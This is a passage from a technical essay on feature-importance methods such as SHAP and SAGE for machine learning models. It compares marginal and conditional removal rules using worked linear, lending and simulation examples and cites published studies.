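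For any number of features, the sum of the marginal scores depends only on how the model behaves on real rows, because the full and empty coalitions use no others. But dividing the sum among the features also requires evaluating the model on artificial rows. If ten correlated features are added one at a time, nine of the eleven coalitions mix a row's own values with values from other rows. Most of the comparisons behind each score then depend on model behaviour that the training data barely constrain.

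This also makes the scores easier to manipulate. Hooker and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who distorted the results of two explanation methods, including SHAP, by changing a model's output only at inputs outside the feature distribution. The owner of tree B could do the same by replacing it with tree A, which would remove age from the scores without changing the prediction for any real person.

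### Equal predictions, different scores

The clearest case is an exact duplicate. Let $X_2$ be a copy of $X_1$, with variance 1, and let the outcome be $2X_1$ plus noise. The following models make identical predictions for every real case:

| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| $3x_1 - x_2$ | 6 and −2 | 2 and 2 |

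For any linear model whose two coefficients add up to 2, each feature's marginal score is twice its coefficient. The model $11x_1 - 9x_2$ would give scores of 22 and −18. The data determine only the sum of the scores, which is 4, and the training algorithm determines how that sum is split between the features. Ridge regression, which penalizes large squared coefficients, would give equal coefficients. A program that deletes redundant columns would produce either $2x_1$ or $2x_2$.

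Near-duplicate features cause almost the same trouble. Suppose the true coefficients are 1 and 1, the correlation is 0.999 and the noise has variance 1. With 200 cases, ordinary least squares estimates the sum of the coefficients well, but its estimate of half their difference has a standard error of about 1.6. Fitted coefficients of 2.6 and −0.6 would not be unusual. They would raise the expected loss by only about 0.005, but the marginal scores would change from 2 and 2 to 5.2 and −1.2, while the conditional scores would stay at about 2 each. Retraining such a model on a fresh sample may therefore change its marginal scores considerably while hardly changing its predictions.

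### Useful features with negative scores

The earlier table of linear models included an optimal model with a negative marginal score. The same scores arise when an optimal model predicts body fat as $2X_1 - X_2$, where $X_1$ is weight and $X_2$ is height. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Height has a negative coefficient because, among people of the same weight, taller people have less fat.

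| | Added first | Added second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, marginal | 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Height, marginal | −2.2 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Weight, conditional | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Height, conditional | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

When only height is known, marginal removal replaces weight with its average, and the restricted model predicts $-X_2$, which means less fat for taller people. But taller people in this population are usually heavier and have more fat on average, so the best prediction from height alone is $0.6X_2$. The marginal prediction goes in the wrong direction and raises the loss by 2.2. Adding height once weight is known lowers the loss by 1, which is not enough to offset that increase.

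A negative marginal score is therefore not a reason to delete a feature. Dropping height and retraining the model would raise the loss by 0.36, a fifth of the model's total predictive power of 1.8. In an optimal linear model with two positively correlated features, the feature with the smaller coefficient in absolute value gets a negative score whenever the coefficients have opposite signs and the smaller is less than $r$ times the larger in absolute value. In this example, $r$ times the larger is 1.6.

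### A model that cancels itself

The zero score for unused features has no converse, because a model can depend heavily on two features that both score zero. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, use the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ in a proof about permutation tests. $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the outcome $Y$ is unrelated to both. All variables have mean 0 and variance 1. On real data the two terms always cancel, so the model predicts 0 for everyone. Marginal removal separates them:

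| Features known | Prediction | Expected squared error | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 2 | −1 |
| $X_2$ | $-X_2$ | 2 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each feature contributes −1 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so both marginal scores are 0. The size of the coefficients doesn't affect the scores. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, each feature alone would have a predictive power of −100, and both scores would still be 0.

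In the permutation test, by contrast, shuffling $X_1$ raises the loss from 1 to 3, so its importance is 2, although it has no relation to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues conclude that a nonzero permutation score does not imply an association with the target. The Shapley average avoids this misleading score, but it also hides the formula's dependence on the two columns staying equal. An analyst who saw only the marginal scores could not distinguish this model from one that uses neither feature. The separate contributions of −1 and 1 would show the difference, and any program that samples orders already calculates them. Under conditional removal, the restricted model predicts 0 whichever features are known, so even the separate contributions are zero.

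### When strange inputs are informative

Defenders of marginal removal can reply that some of these results are warnings worth having. The models $2x_1$ and $3x_1 - x_2$ are equivalent only while the two columns match. Suppose they come from separate sensors, and one fails and reports the average value, 0, for everyone. The expected loss then rises as follows:

| Model | First sensor fails | Second sensor fails |
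|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 4 | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $3x_1 - x_2$ | 9 | 1 |

These differences matter to anyone who has to run the model. Conditional scores are the same for all three models, so they cannot reveal the differences. Marginal removal can, because in a linear model it amounts to replacing a column with its average. The same reasoning applies when a model is used in a new hospital or country where two features are less closely related.

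The reply holds better for the predictive power of individual coalitions than for the Shapley average. The second and third models are equally vulnerable to losing the second sensor, but that feature scores 2 in one and −2 in the other. In the self-cancelling model, the scores don't show any vulnerability. An analyst worried about a broken sensor should therefore look at the rise in loss when that feature is missing and all the others are known.

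Marginal removal also tests an extreme change, in which the missing features become independent of the known ones. Real changes are often milder. If the outcome continued to follow $X_1$, the expected loss of $3x_1 - x_2$ would rise by 2 if the two columns became independent, but by only 0.2 if their correlation fell from 1 to 0.9. Marginal removal also produces some combinations that will never occur in any population, such as licensed 12-year-olds, and a model's predictions for these are little guide to how it would perform after a realistic change.

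### Restricting the model to plausible inputs

A rule that evaluates the model only at realistic inputs, such as a restricted form of marginal removal, cannot always both give unused features zero and divide up the model's whole predictive power. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact duplicates, the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ agree on all real data, so the rule gives them the same scores. If unused features must score zero, then $X_2$ scores zero because the first model doesn't use it, and $X_1$ scores zero because the second model doesn't use it. But the scores have to add up to 4 to account for the whole predictive power.

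The simplest version discards the impossible combinations and averages over the rest. In the driving example, a 12-year-old can then be paired only with the value "no licence", while an older person can still be paired with either value. Both trees now get the same scores, 2.5 for age and 22.5 for the licence. This removes the dependence on extrapolation, but age no longer scores zero in tree A. Discarding rows makes the substituted licence value depend on age, so age gets credit as a proxy. The scores are close to the conditional scores of 3.1 and 21.9.

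With continuous features, the analyst also has to decide how unusual a combination must be before discarding it. This requires estimating which values go together, and few of the mixed rows may remain in a table with many correlated columns. Hooker and colleagues see a similar danger in plots of the average prediction against one feature. If the average at each value includes only the cases for which that value is plausible, changes caused by $X_2$ can appear to come from $X_1$.

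Other approaches change how the replacement values are generated. Ewald and colleagues describe relative feature importance, a version of the permutation test in which the analyst chooses a set of features that must keep their relationship with the shuffled feature. An empty set gives the ordinary permutation test, and the set of all other features gives a conditional one. An analyst can, for instance, preserve the link between age and licence while breaking others. The choice of set needs justification, and the shuffled values can still form impossible rows when combined with features outside it.

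Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three designs that they report reduce or eliminate extrapolation. The first measures how much a model relies on a feature with conditional replacements. The second uses knockoffs, which are synthetic features that imitate the correlations among the real ones. The third restricts accumulated local effects, a method that follows how predictions change over small steps in a feature. Conditional replacements are more demanding to apply to a Shapley average than to one feature at a time, because ten features form 1,022 coalitions that are neither empty nor full, compared with ten ways to leave out a single feature.

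Hooker and colleagues tested four alternatives to ordinary shuffling: drawing the feature's values conditional on all the other features, dropping the feature and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, and combining conditional draws with retraining. On simulated datasets of 200 cases, all four ranked the features in the same order and gave correlated features less importance as the correlation grew. Hooker and colleagues consider the last method the best, although its scores, like those of any method that involves retraining, no longer describe the original model alone.

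Rozenfeld would keep marginal removal and address the extrapolation itself, arguing that the trouble comes from sparse data or a model that extrapolates poorly, and that analysts can often partly fix both. The linear models in the simulation by Hooker and colleagues partly support this, since they ranked the features correctly despite the correlation. But they had an advantage, because the true relationship was linear everywhere, including where there were no data. In most applications nobody knows that, and collecting more data will not help with combinations of features that don't occur, such as a 12-year-old with a driver's license.

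## The argument over which removal rule is right

Rozenfeld prefers marginal removal, building on a causal argument from 2019. Opponents reply that marginal removal can hide a model's dependence on sensitive features such as ethnicity. A third group wants to use causal knowledge about the features themselves.

A small lending model can be used to compare these positions. Half of a bank's applicants belong to ethnic group A and half to group B, and they live in two postcodes of equal size. The first postcode is home to 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so ethnicity and postcode have a correlation of 0.6. The model uses postcode but not ethnicity. It predicts a default risk of 30 per cent in the first postcode and 10 per cent in the second, which are the true rates for both groups. With outcomes coded as 0 or 100 and squared error as the loss, the model's predictive power is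 100.

Marginal removal gives all 100 to postcode and nothing to ethnicity. Under conditional removal, the prediction for an applicant known only to belong to group A is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for group B. Ethnicity therefore contributes 36 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after postcode. Its score is the average, 18, and postcode scores 82.

### The causal case for marginal removal

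The original definition of SHAP used conditional removal, but its authors approximated it with marginal removal because the conditional distribution is hard to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" the software with better conditional estimates. Their argument has four premises:

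1. The thing to explain is the function $f$, a system that turns inputs into an output.
2. The inputs in the computer are distinct from the features of the real person, so an analyst can set an input whatever caused the feature.
3. Evaluating a coalition means setting its inputs to their observed values, which is an intervention.
4. The intervention leaves the remaining inputs unaffected, so they keep their usual joint distribution.

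It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is marginal removal. The $do$ notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. If a loan officer observes that an applicant lives in the first postcode, the probability that the applicant belongs to group A rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the officer types the first postcode into a randomly chosen application, that probability stays at 50 per cent. The missing inputs also keep their relations with one another, so the argument supports marginal removal and not the product of marginals.

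One attraction of the argument is that it requires little causal knowledge. An analyst needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, not why ethnicity and postcode are correlated.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They compared each rule's Shapley values with a known correct answer, the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and marginal removal came much closer. But for a linear model that answer is the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison assumes that marginal removal is right. A comparison that favors conditional removal has the same problem. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) report that assuming independent features can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, but they measure error against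 the "true" Shapley values, by which they mean the conditional ones.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise is a choice about what to explain, and some users need to explain something else. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, imagine one formula in two settings. The model returns $X_1$ and ignores a correlated feature, $X_2$. In a court, $X_1$ is a record of reoffending and $X_2$ is race, and they think the explanation should give race no credit. In a hospital, $X_1$ is a high heart rate and $X_2$ is obesity. There they want obesity to get some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and with it the predicted risk of a heart attack. The hospital case supports conditional removal less than it seems to, because losing weight would lower the predicted risk only if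 obesity affects heart rate, and conditional removal would give obesity the same credit if a third factor caused both.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) reject the second premise in *Causal Shapley Values*. They don't separate a model's inputs from the features in the world, because doing so leaves only direct effects. A genetic marker that acts only through other measurements would then get no credit, although people usually count root causes when they explain an event. This objection is a reason to ask a different question, but it doesn't show that Janzing and colleagues answered theirs wrongly.

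The second premise has a more practical problem when some inputs are computed from others. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with features $X_1$, $X_2$ and their product $X_3$. A bank's software might calculate a debt-to-income ratio from two other fields. Nobody can set the ratio separately without bypassing part of the system, so whether the premise holds depends on where the analyst thinks the system begins. Treating only the raw fields as inputs would solve this.

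Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. The equation correctly gives the effect of setting the known inputs, but this doesn't show that a feature is "missing" in the relevant sense when the others are set by hand. A clerk who has lost an applicant's postcode and knows only their ethnicity is also missing information, and the clerk's best guess at the model's output is the conditional average given that ethnicity. An analyst can accept the equation and still take "missing" to mean unknown, as the postcode is to the clerk.

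Marginal removal can also fail because the average may include inputs for which the model has no output. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls a coalition's value undefined in this case. For example, if the bank's software looks up a risk figure for each pair of postcode and county, a postcode paired with the wrong county has no entry in the table. This is worse than poor extrapolation, where the model still returns a number.

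### From predictions to expected loss

Janzing and colleagues explain single predictions, and they specify in a footnote that their $Y$ is the system's output, not a property of the external world. In SAGE, $Y$ is what happened to the real applicant.

Part of the argument still holds after the change. The restricted model is the same, so a feature that the model never uses still scores zero. Comparing the restricted model's predictions with the real outcome also makes sense, because overwriting a field in the computer does not affect whether the applicant repays.

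But the score no longer describes only how the output responds to the input. Suppose the model also uses income, and its prediction starts at 20 per cent, then moves up or down by 10 points depending on postcode and by 5 points depending on income. Assume these predictions match the true default rates, and let $r$ be the correlation between living in the first postcode and having a low income.

| $r$ | Effect of postcode on a prediction | Marginal SAGE value of postcode |
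|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 10 points | 70 |
| 0 | 10 points | 100 |
| 0.6 | 10 points | 130 |

The middle column is the marginal Shapley value of a single prediction, ignoring its sign, and it is the same in every row. The last column follows the earlier formula, $b_1^2 + r\,b_1b_2$. Marginal removal replaces the missing income with an average, but the repayment record still reflects the applicant's real income. The loss compares predictions with that record, so it still depends on the correlation that marginal removal took out of the inputs.

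The causal argument therefore justifies a way of forming predictions, but not scoring them against the real applicant's outcome. Once an analyst scores them that way, the result depends on the population as well as the model.

### The case for respecting the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the opposing case. They argue from the fact that models with different formulas, like the two decision trees earlier, can agree on all real data. If a lending model uses ethnicity as an input and an applicant's other fields determine ethnicity exactly, the lender can replace that input with a formula that infers ethnicity from the other fields. The marginal score for ethnicity then falls to zero, although no applicant's prediction changes.

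They showed a version of this on US census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and fine-tuned networks made identical predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data. Sex had a marginal score of zero in the fine-tuned network, but the two networks had similar conditional scores. These results are directly relevant to loss-based scores because the researchers measured the average probability that the model gave to the true class.

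Frye and colleagues conclude that models with equivalent behaviour have the same gender bias, and that marginal scores hide this bias while conditional scores reveal it. They are right if bias means unequal predictions. If bias means using sex as an input, the marginal score of zero is accurate, and the conditional scores are too similar across the models to show that the developers changed anything, which is a drawback.

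Another of their experiments tested whether conditional scores describe the data. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those questions. Shapley values based on the accuracy of the retrained forests agreed with the conditional scores of the single original forest.

A third experiment tested explanations of single predictions. Each synthetic data point had 20 features, and in the 1 per cent that were outliers, the first five were inconsistent with the rest. The detector found every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five features the five highest values. Marginal removal failed in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two thirds with the most noise, while conditional removal failed far less often. The test suits conditional removal, though,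 because these outliers are defined by a break in the correlations between features.

Stability is a less convincing argument for the conditional rule. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two collinear features have equal effects and symmetric causal positions, retraining can reverse their order under conditional removal too. These reversals may matter little, because near-duplicates have almost equal conditional scores. The paper's experiment is weaker evidence about conditional removal, because it used a software option that only approximates it.

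*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that conditional Shapley values made human analysts significantly more confident without making them more accurate. Explanations based on realistic inputs may be easier to believe, which is a risk if they don't improve decisions.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both sides are right, for different purposes. They call marginal removal "true to the model" and conditional removal "true to the data". Their two main supporting experiments both use Shapley values of predictions instead of losses.

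The first experiment used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by either marginal or conditional Shapley values. They then replaced as many as ten features with their average values, in ranked order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. Following the marginal ranking lowered the log odds much more than following the conditional ranking.

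This result was close to guaranteed, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The test also only edits data, whereas a real applicant who changes one feature may change others. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job to get a loan may also have to move.

The second experiment used gene activity data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The fitted model was a lasso, which is linear and tends to keep only one of several correlated features. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional rule also credited genes that the lasso had dropped.

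But switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, gave a similar improvement while keeping marginal removal. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A scientist interested in the data may therefore be able to choose a suitable model instead of using conditional removal.

The slogan separates two purposes well but describes the rules less accurately. Suppose the bank's model is wrong and the true default rate is 20 per cent in both postcodes. Ethnicity then has no relation to default, so a score based on the data alone would be zero. Its conditional score is still −18, because knowing ethnicity helps to reproduce the model's mistake. Michiels and colleagues object to the slogan on similar grounds and call conditional values true to both the model and the data. Marginal SAGE values also depend on both, as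 the example with income showed.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* also states that being true to the model is best for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticizes this as a value judgment that separates a model from the people it affects. For a bank's model, this separation leaves out who lives in each postcode.

Sarpong and Commey replace the slogan with two questions. Marginal removal measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a baseline value, and conditional removal measures how the expected prediction changes once the feature is observed. They recommend that researchers name the version they compute in every paper. This is good advice, but the analyst still has to decide which question matters.

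Michiels and colleagues would report both kinds of information by splitting each conditional value into a direct part and a part that works through dependent features. For an applicant from group A in the first postcode, whose predicted risk is 10 points above average, conditional Shapley values assign 7 points to postcode and 3 to ethnicity. Postcode's 7 points are all direct, while ethnicity's 3 points all come from its link with postcode. Postcode's direct part still differs from its marginal value of 10, because in half of the orders ethnicity comes first and has already predicted some of postcode's effect.

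### Questions for a lending audit

Auditors may want to know several things about the bank's original model, and the two scores answer only some of them.

| Question | Answer | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the ethnicity field? | No | Read the list of inputs |
| How much accuracy is lost if someone scrambles the ethnicity field? | None | Marginal removal |
| How much of the model's accuracy can ethnicity recover alone? | 36 out of 100 | Conditional removal, ethnicity only |
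| Do the groups receive different predictions? | Yes, 26 and 14 per cent on average | Compare the group averages |
| Do they still differ within a postcode? | No | Compare applicants in the same postcode |

The table omits the conditional score of 18 because an auditor can learn more from the two contributions averaged to produce it, 36 and zero.

Loss-based scores can also miss unequal treatment altogether. Suppose the true default rates in the two postcodes are 25 and 15 per cent, while the model still predicts 30 and 10. The model doubles the true difference, so ethnicity and postcode both score zero under either rule, like the feature with the doubled coefficient earlier. The average predictions for the two ethnic groups still differ by 12 points. If the auditor explains the variance of the predictions instead of the loss, ethnicity again scores 18 under conditional removal.

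Kumar and colleagues note that conditional removal can help reveal redlining, in which a proxy such as postcode stands in for ethnicity, but they call the choice between the rules a catch-22 because both have serious drawbacks. For the direct questions in the table, an auditor can often avoid this choice by comparing predictions between groups. Chen and colleagues concede that ordinary correlation analysis can also identify proxies.

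### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Neither rule depends on why ethnicity and postcode are correlated. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep conditional removal but average only over orderings that add known causes before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom, so two features that contribute equally to every coalition may receive different scores. The other axioms still hold, and the method works with partial causal knowledge, even if only one cause and its effect are known.

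Heskes and colleagues still average over all feature orders but change the removal rule. They define the restricted model as the average prediction after an intervention in the world, so setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes. The method satisfies all four Shapley axioms, but the analyst must supply at least a partial causal order. For features with no order between them, the analyst must decide whether they influence each other or share a hidden cause.

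Both methods can be applied to the expected loss of the bank's model:

| Method | Ethnicity | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 100 |
| Conditional | 18 | 82 |
| Asymmetric, ethnicity first | 36 | 64 |
| Asymmetric, postcode first | 0 | 100 |
| Causal, if ethnicity affects postcode | 18 | 82 |
| Causal, if a hidden factor causes both | 0 | 100 |

If ethnicity affects where people live, for example through housing discrimination, the causal scores equal the conditional ones. If the correlation comes only from a shared cause, changing ethnicity would not change the postcode, and the causal scores equal the marginal ones. More generally, marginal removal amounts to assuming no causal links among the features, as Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 survey.

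Putting ethnicity before postcode credits ethnicity with everything it predicts through postcode. In a census experiment, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small symmetric score but the largest asymmetric score, about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

Putting postcode first suits an auditor who regards postcode as a legitimate reason for different predictions and wants to know whether ethnicity has any further influence. The same researchers tested this on two simulated university admissions datasets. In both, the university admitted more men than women, partly because men and women applied to different departments. In the second, men also benefited more often from unrecorded referrals. With department placed before gender, gender scored zero in the first dataset and above zero in the second.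 Its ordinary Shapley value was nonzero in both. The test works only after someone has decided that choice of department is a fair reason for different admission rates. Deciding whether postcode is a fair reason to refuse a loan likewise takes a legal and moral judgment, which can't be derived from a removal rule.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* applies asymmetric scores to SAGE, using data from 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Performance was measured by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients whose outcomes the model ranks correctly (guessing gives 0.5). The full model reached 0.754, and leaving out the genes lowered this only to 0.731. The symmetric conditional score for the genes was 0.130. Requiring the genes to come before disease stage raised their score to 0.173 and lowered the score for stage from 0.091 to 0.062. The researchers argue that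 asymmetry fits poorly with marginal removal, because it makes little sense to account for direction while ignoring correlation. In the lending model, for example, ethnicity would have a marginal score of zero in any order.

Giving up symmetry makes Shapley values sensitive to the causal order an analyst assumes. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 if two independent binary features differ. When it returns 1, each feature has a Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst assumes that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric values are 0 and ½, even if the causal link between the features has zero strength. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

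Causal values are less sensitive in that case but still depend on the causal assumptions. In a bicycle rental example, Heskes and colleagues compared an October day and a December day in 2012, both at about 13 degrees and with similar predictions. Marginal values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, and asymmetric values attributed them mainly to season. Causal values divided the credit between temperature and season, reflecting that 13 degrees is warm for December. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, but leave it to future user studies to confirm that such values meet practitioners' needs.

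### Rozenfeld's objection to conditional removal

Rozenfeld uses asymmetric values to argue against the conditional rule. In the lending table, placing ethnicity first gives scores of 36 for ethnicity and 64 for postcode, while placing postcode first gives 0 and 100. Averaging the two orderings gives the conditional scores, 18 and 82. Rozenfeld infers that conditional removal treats ethnicity as a cause of postcode in one half of the calculation and postcode as a cause of ethnicity in the other, and so considers it "fundamentally flawed" for equating correlation with causation.

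The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also depends on Rozenfeld's assertion that explainability is ultimately about causality, which a user interested in information can reject. Every Shapley value, including the marginal one, is an average over orders, and an order is a causal claim only if someone interprets it as one. The clerk can predict a 26 per cent risk for a member of group A by knowing where the group's members live, without knowing why they live there. The objection does succeed against anyone who reads the score of 18 as the effect of ethnicity on predicted risk.

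Papers from 2025 and 2026 have not settled on Rozenfeld's conclusion. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) criticizes both rules for ignoring causal structure, using an example in which age, education and seniority determine salary. It judges the rules against the process that produces real salaries, so its criticism does not settle how to explain a given model. Gnasso develops confidence intervals for conditional SAGE values. The cancer study also uses conditional removal, and it warns against giving even asymmetric scores a causal interpretation without further assumptions.

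## What the scores reveal about the data

A researcher who trains a model on patient records usually wants to learn about the disease, not the model. To do this, the researcher needs to know what a zero or non-zero score implies about the relation between a feature and the target. Ewald and colleagues worked this out for SAGE and several related measures. Their answers depend on the removal rule and the loss, and most hold only if the model is optimal.

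### Three kinds of association

A feature is associated with the target on its own if learning its value changes the distribution of the target. It is associated given all other features if learning its value still changes that distribution when all the other features are already known. A feature can also be associated with the target given a particular subset of the others. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers, who may want to know which ones are related to a disease, whether the best possible prediction requires a certain biomarker, and whether a few others could replace it.

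These associations do not imply one another. In the earlier example where the target records whether two coins differ, neither coin is associated with the target on its own, but each becomes associated with it once the other is known. Conversely, a noisy copy of a useful feature is associated with the target on its own but adds nothing once the original is known. A single score therefore cannot reliably test for more than one kind of association.

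### Reading a conditional score

Suppose the model is optimal under squared error or cross-entropy. If a feature is independent of the target given some coalition, adding it to that coalition doesn't change the best prediction, so its contribution there is zero. If this holds for every coalition, the feature's conditional SAGE value is zero. A non-zero value therefore implies that the feature is associated with the target given at least one subset of the other features, possibly the empty one, but it doesn't show which.

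Under cross-entropy, the converse also holds. The score is then an average of conditional mutual information terms, each of which is never negative and equals zero only under conditional independence. The average is zero only if every term is zero, so a score of exactly zero implies that the feature is independent of the target given every subset of the other features, including the empty set.

The separate contributions allow more specific conclusions:

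| Quantity, for an optimal model | What a non-zero value implies |
|---|---|
| Conditional predictive power of the feature alone | Association on its own |
| Conditional contribution to a chosen coalition | Association given that coalition |
| LOCO | Association given all other features |
| Conditional SAGE value | Association given at least one subset |

Ewald and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain their model is optimal, and a non-zero score from a poor model may be misleading. The coin-toss bug had a score of −25 although the coin was unrelated to blood pressure. Positive scores are more reliable under squared error, because a model's errors can only lower its conditional SAGE values. A feature that is independent of the target given every subset of the other features scores zero in the optimal model, so it cannot score above zero in any other model. This assumes exact conditional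 sampling and unlimited test data.

Conditional permutation is an alternative that needs no assumption about the model. It replaces a feature with a random draw from that feature's distribution given all the other features, and measures the rise in loss. If the feature is independent of the target given the others, the altered rows have the same distribution as the real ones, so the expected loss cannot change, however bad the model is. A non-zero change in expected loss therefore implies that the feature and the target are associated given all the other features.

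### A feature that affects only the variance

The converse fails for squared error because the optimal prediction is a mean, and a feature can affect the target without affecting its mean. Ewald and colleagues prove this with a target whose mean depends on one feature and whose variance depends on another. The optimal model ignores the feature that controls the variance. (In their printed example the variance itself follows a normal distribution, so it would sometimes be negative, but any positive spread would serve.)

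Suppose half of a group of patients take an old drug that leaves their blood pressure unchanged, and the other half take a new drug that raises or lowers it by 10 with equal probability. A doctor would want to know about this difference. But the average change is zero for both drugs, so the optimal model under squared error always predicts zero, and the choice of drug has a SAGE value of zero under either removal rule. If the model instead predicts the probabilities of "down", "unchanged" and "up", and the loss is cross-entropy, the choice of drug has a SAGE value of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

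Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe two common situations in which this problem does not arise. In the first, the target is numerical and equals a function of the features plus noise that is independent of them. In the second, the target is yes-or-no, so its mean determines its whole distribution. In both cases, if a feature's conditional score is zero for a model that is optimal under squared error, the feature is independent of the target given all the other features.

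### No simple rule for marginal scores

Ewald and colleagues give no rule for marginal SAGE values and leave the question to future work. Reyero Lobo and colleagues claim that, for an optimal model, a marginal score is zero exactly when the feature is independent of the target given all the others, which is the minimal axiom discussed earlier. They prove only one direction, that independence implies a zero score.

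A feature with a marginal score of zero can still be necessary for the best prediction. In the two-input model with a coefficient of 1 for weight, −0.8 for height and a correlation of 0.8 between the inputs, the marginal score of height is $b_2^2 + r\,b_1b_2 = 0.64 - 0.64 = 0$. But the best model without height would lose 0.23 of the original 0.36 units of predictive power.

The direction they do prove also needs a qualification, because they assume that an optimal model ignores an irrelevant feature at every input, while optimality constrains a model only at inputs that occur. In the driving example, tree B made the best possible predictions and age added no information about driving hours beyond the licence, yet age had a marginal score of 3.5. Their assumption that no feature is an exact function of the others doesn't exclude this case.

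Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect training to remove most such dependence, since a model that responds to an irrelevant feature generally predicts a little worse than one that ignores it. They tested this in their simulation with ten correlated features, where neighbours had a correlation of 0.6 and the target was

$$Y = X_0 + 2X_1 - X_4^2 + X_7X_8.$$

With gradient boosting and 5,000 cases, marginal SAGE gave an irrelevant feature a score of about zero. At a correlation of 0.6, though, the data contain plenty of information to tell neighbouring features apart. Ewald and colleagues tested a much harder case.

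### A simulation with near-copies

They generated 10,000 observations of five features. $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_2$ was $X_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and $X_4$ was $X_3$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target was

$$Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise again had a standard deviation of 0.1. They trained a linear model with all pairwise interactions and a random forest on 70 per cent of the data and calculated the scores on the rest. Both models fitted very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 for the linear model and 0.994 for the forest.

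The exact scores for the true function follow from the definitions:

| Feature | Predictive power alone | LOCO | Conditional SAGE | Marginal SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| $X_4$ | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 1.515 |
| $X_5$ | 1.00 | 2.01 | 1.67 | 1.505 |

In the experiment, the conditional SAGE values correctly identified $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, the three features associated with the target given some subset. LOCO identified only $X_5$, which Ewald and colleagues count as correct because they take $X_5$ to be the only feature associated with the target given all the others. But $X_4$ also meets that condition, because it appears in the formula and $X_3$ cannot replace it completely. Leaving $X_4$ out would raise the lowest possible loss from 0.01 to 0.03. Its LOCO score is easy to mistake for zero on a chart because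 it is only about 1 per cent of the score for $X_5$.

The forest's marginal scores resembled its conditional ones. Most of the linear model's marginal scores were negative, although the true function has no negative marginal scores and the model's predictions were nearly perfect.

The term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which the model learned by accident, is part of the explanation. As in the earlier self-cancelling model, either half alone raises the loss, here by 0.13. Ewald and colleagues use this to explain why $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have negative predictive power alone. This increase doesn't explain negative SAGE values, because the rise and later fall in loss cancel in the Shapley average.

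The interaction terms are a more likely cause. Suppose the model also contains $c(x_1 - x_2)x_5$, which is close to zero on every real row. If $X_5$ is added after one of the near-copies but before the other, marginal removal leaves a term such as $c\,x_1x_5$, and the loss rises by $c^2$. This increase lowers $X_5$'s score, but the near-copy added last gets credit for reversing it. $X_5$ falls between the two near-copies in a third of all orders, so its score drops by $c^2/3$ on average.

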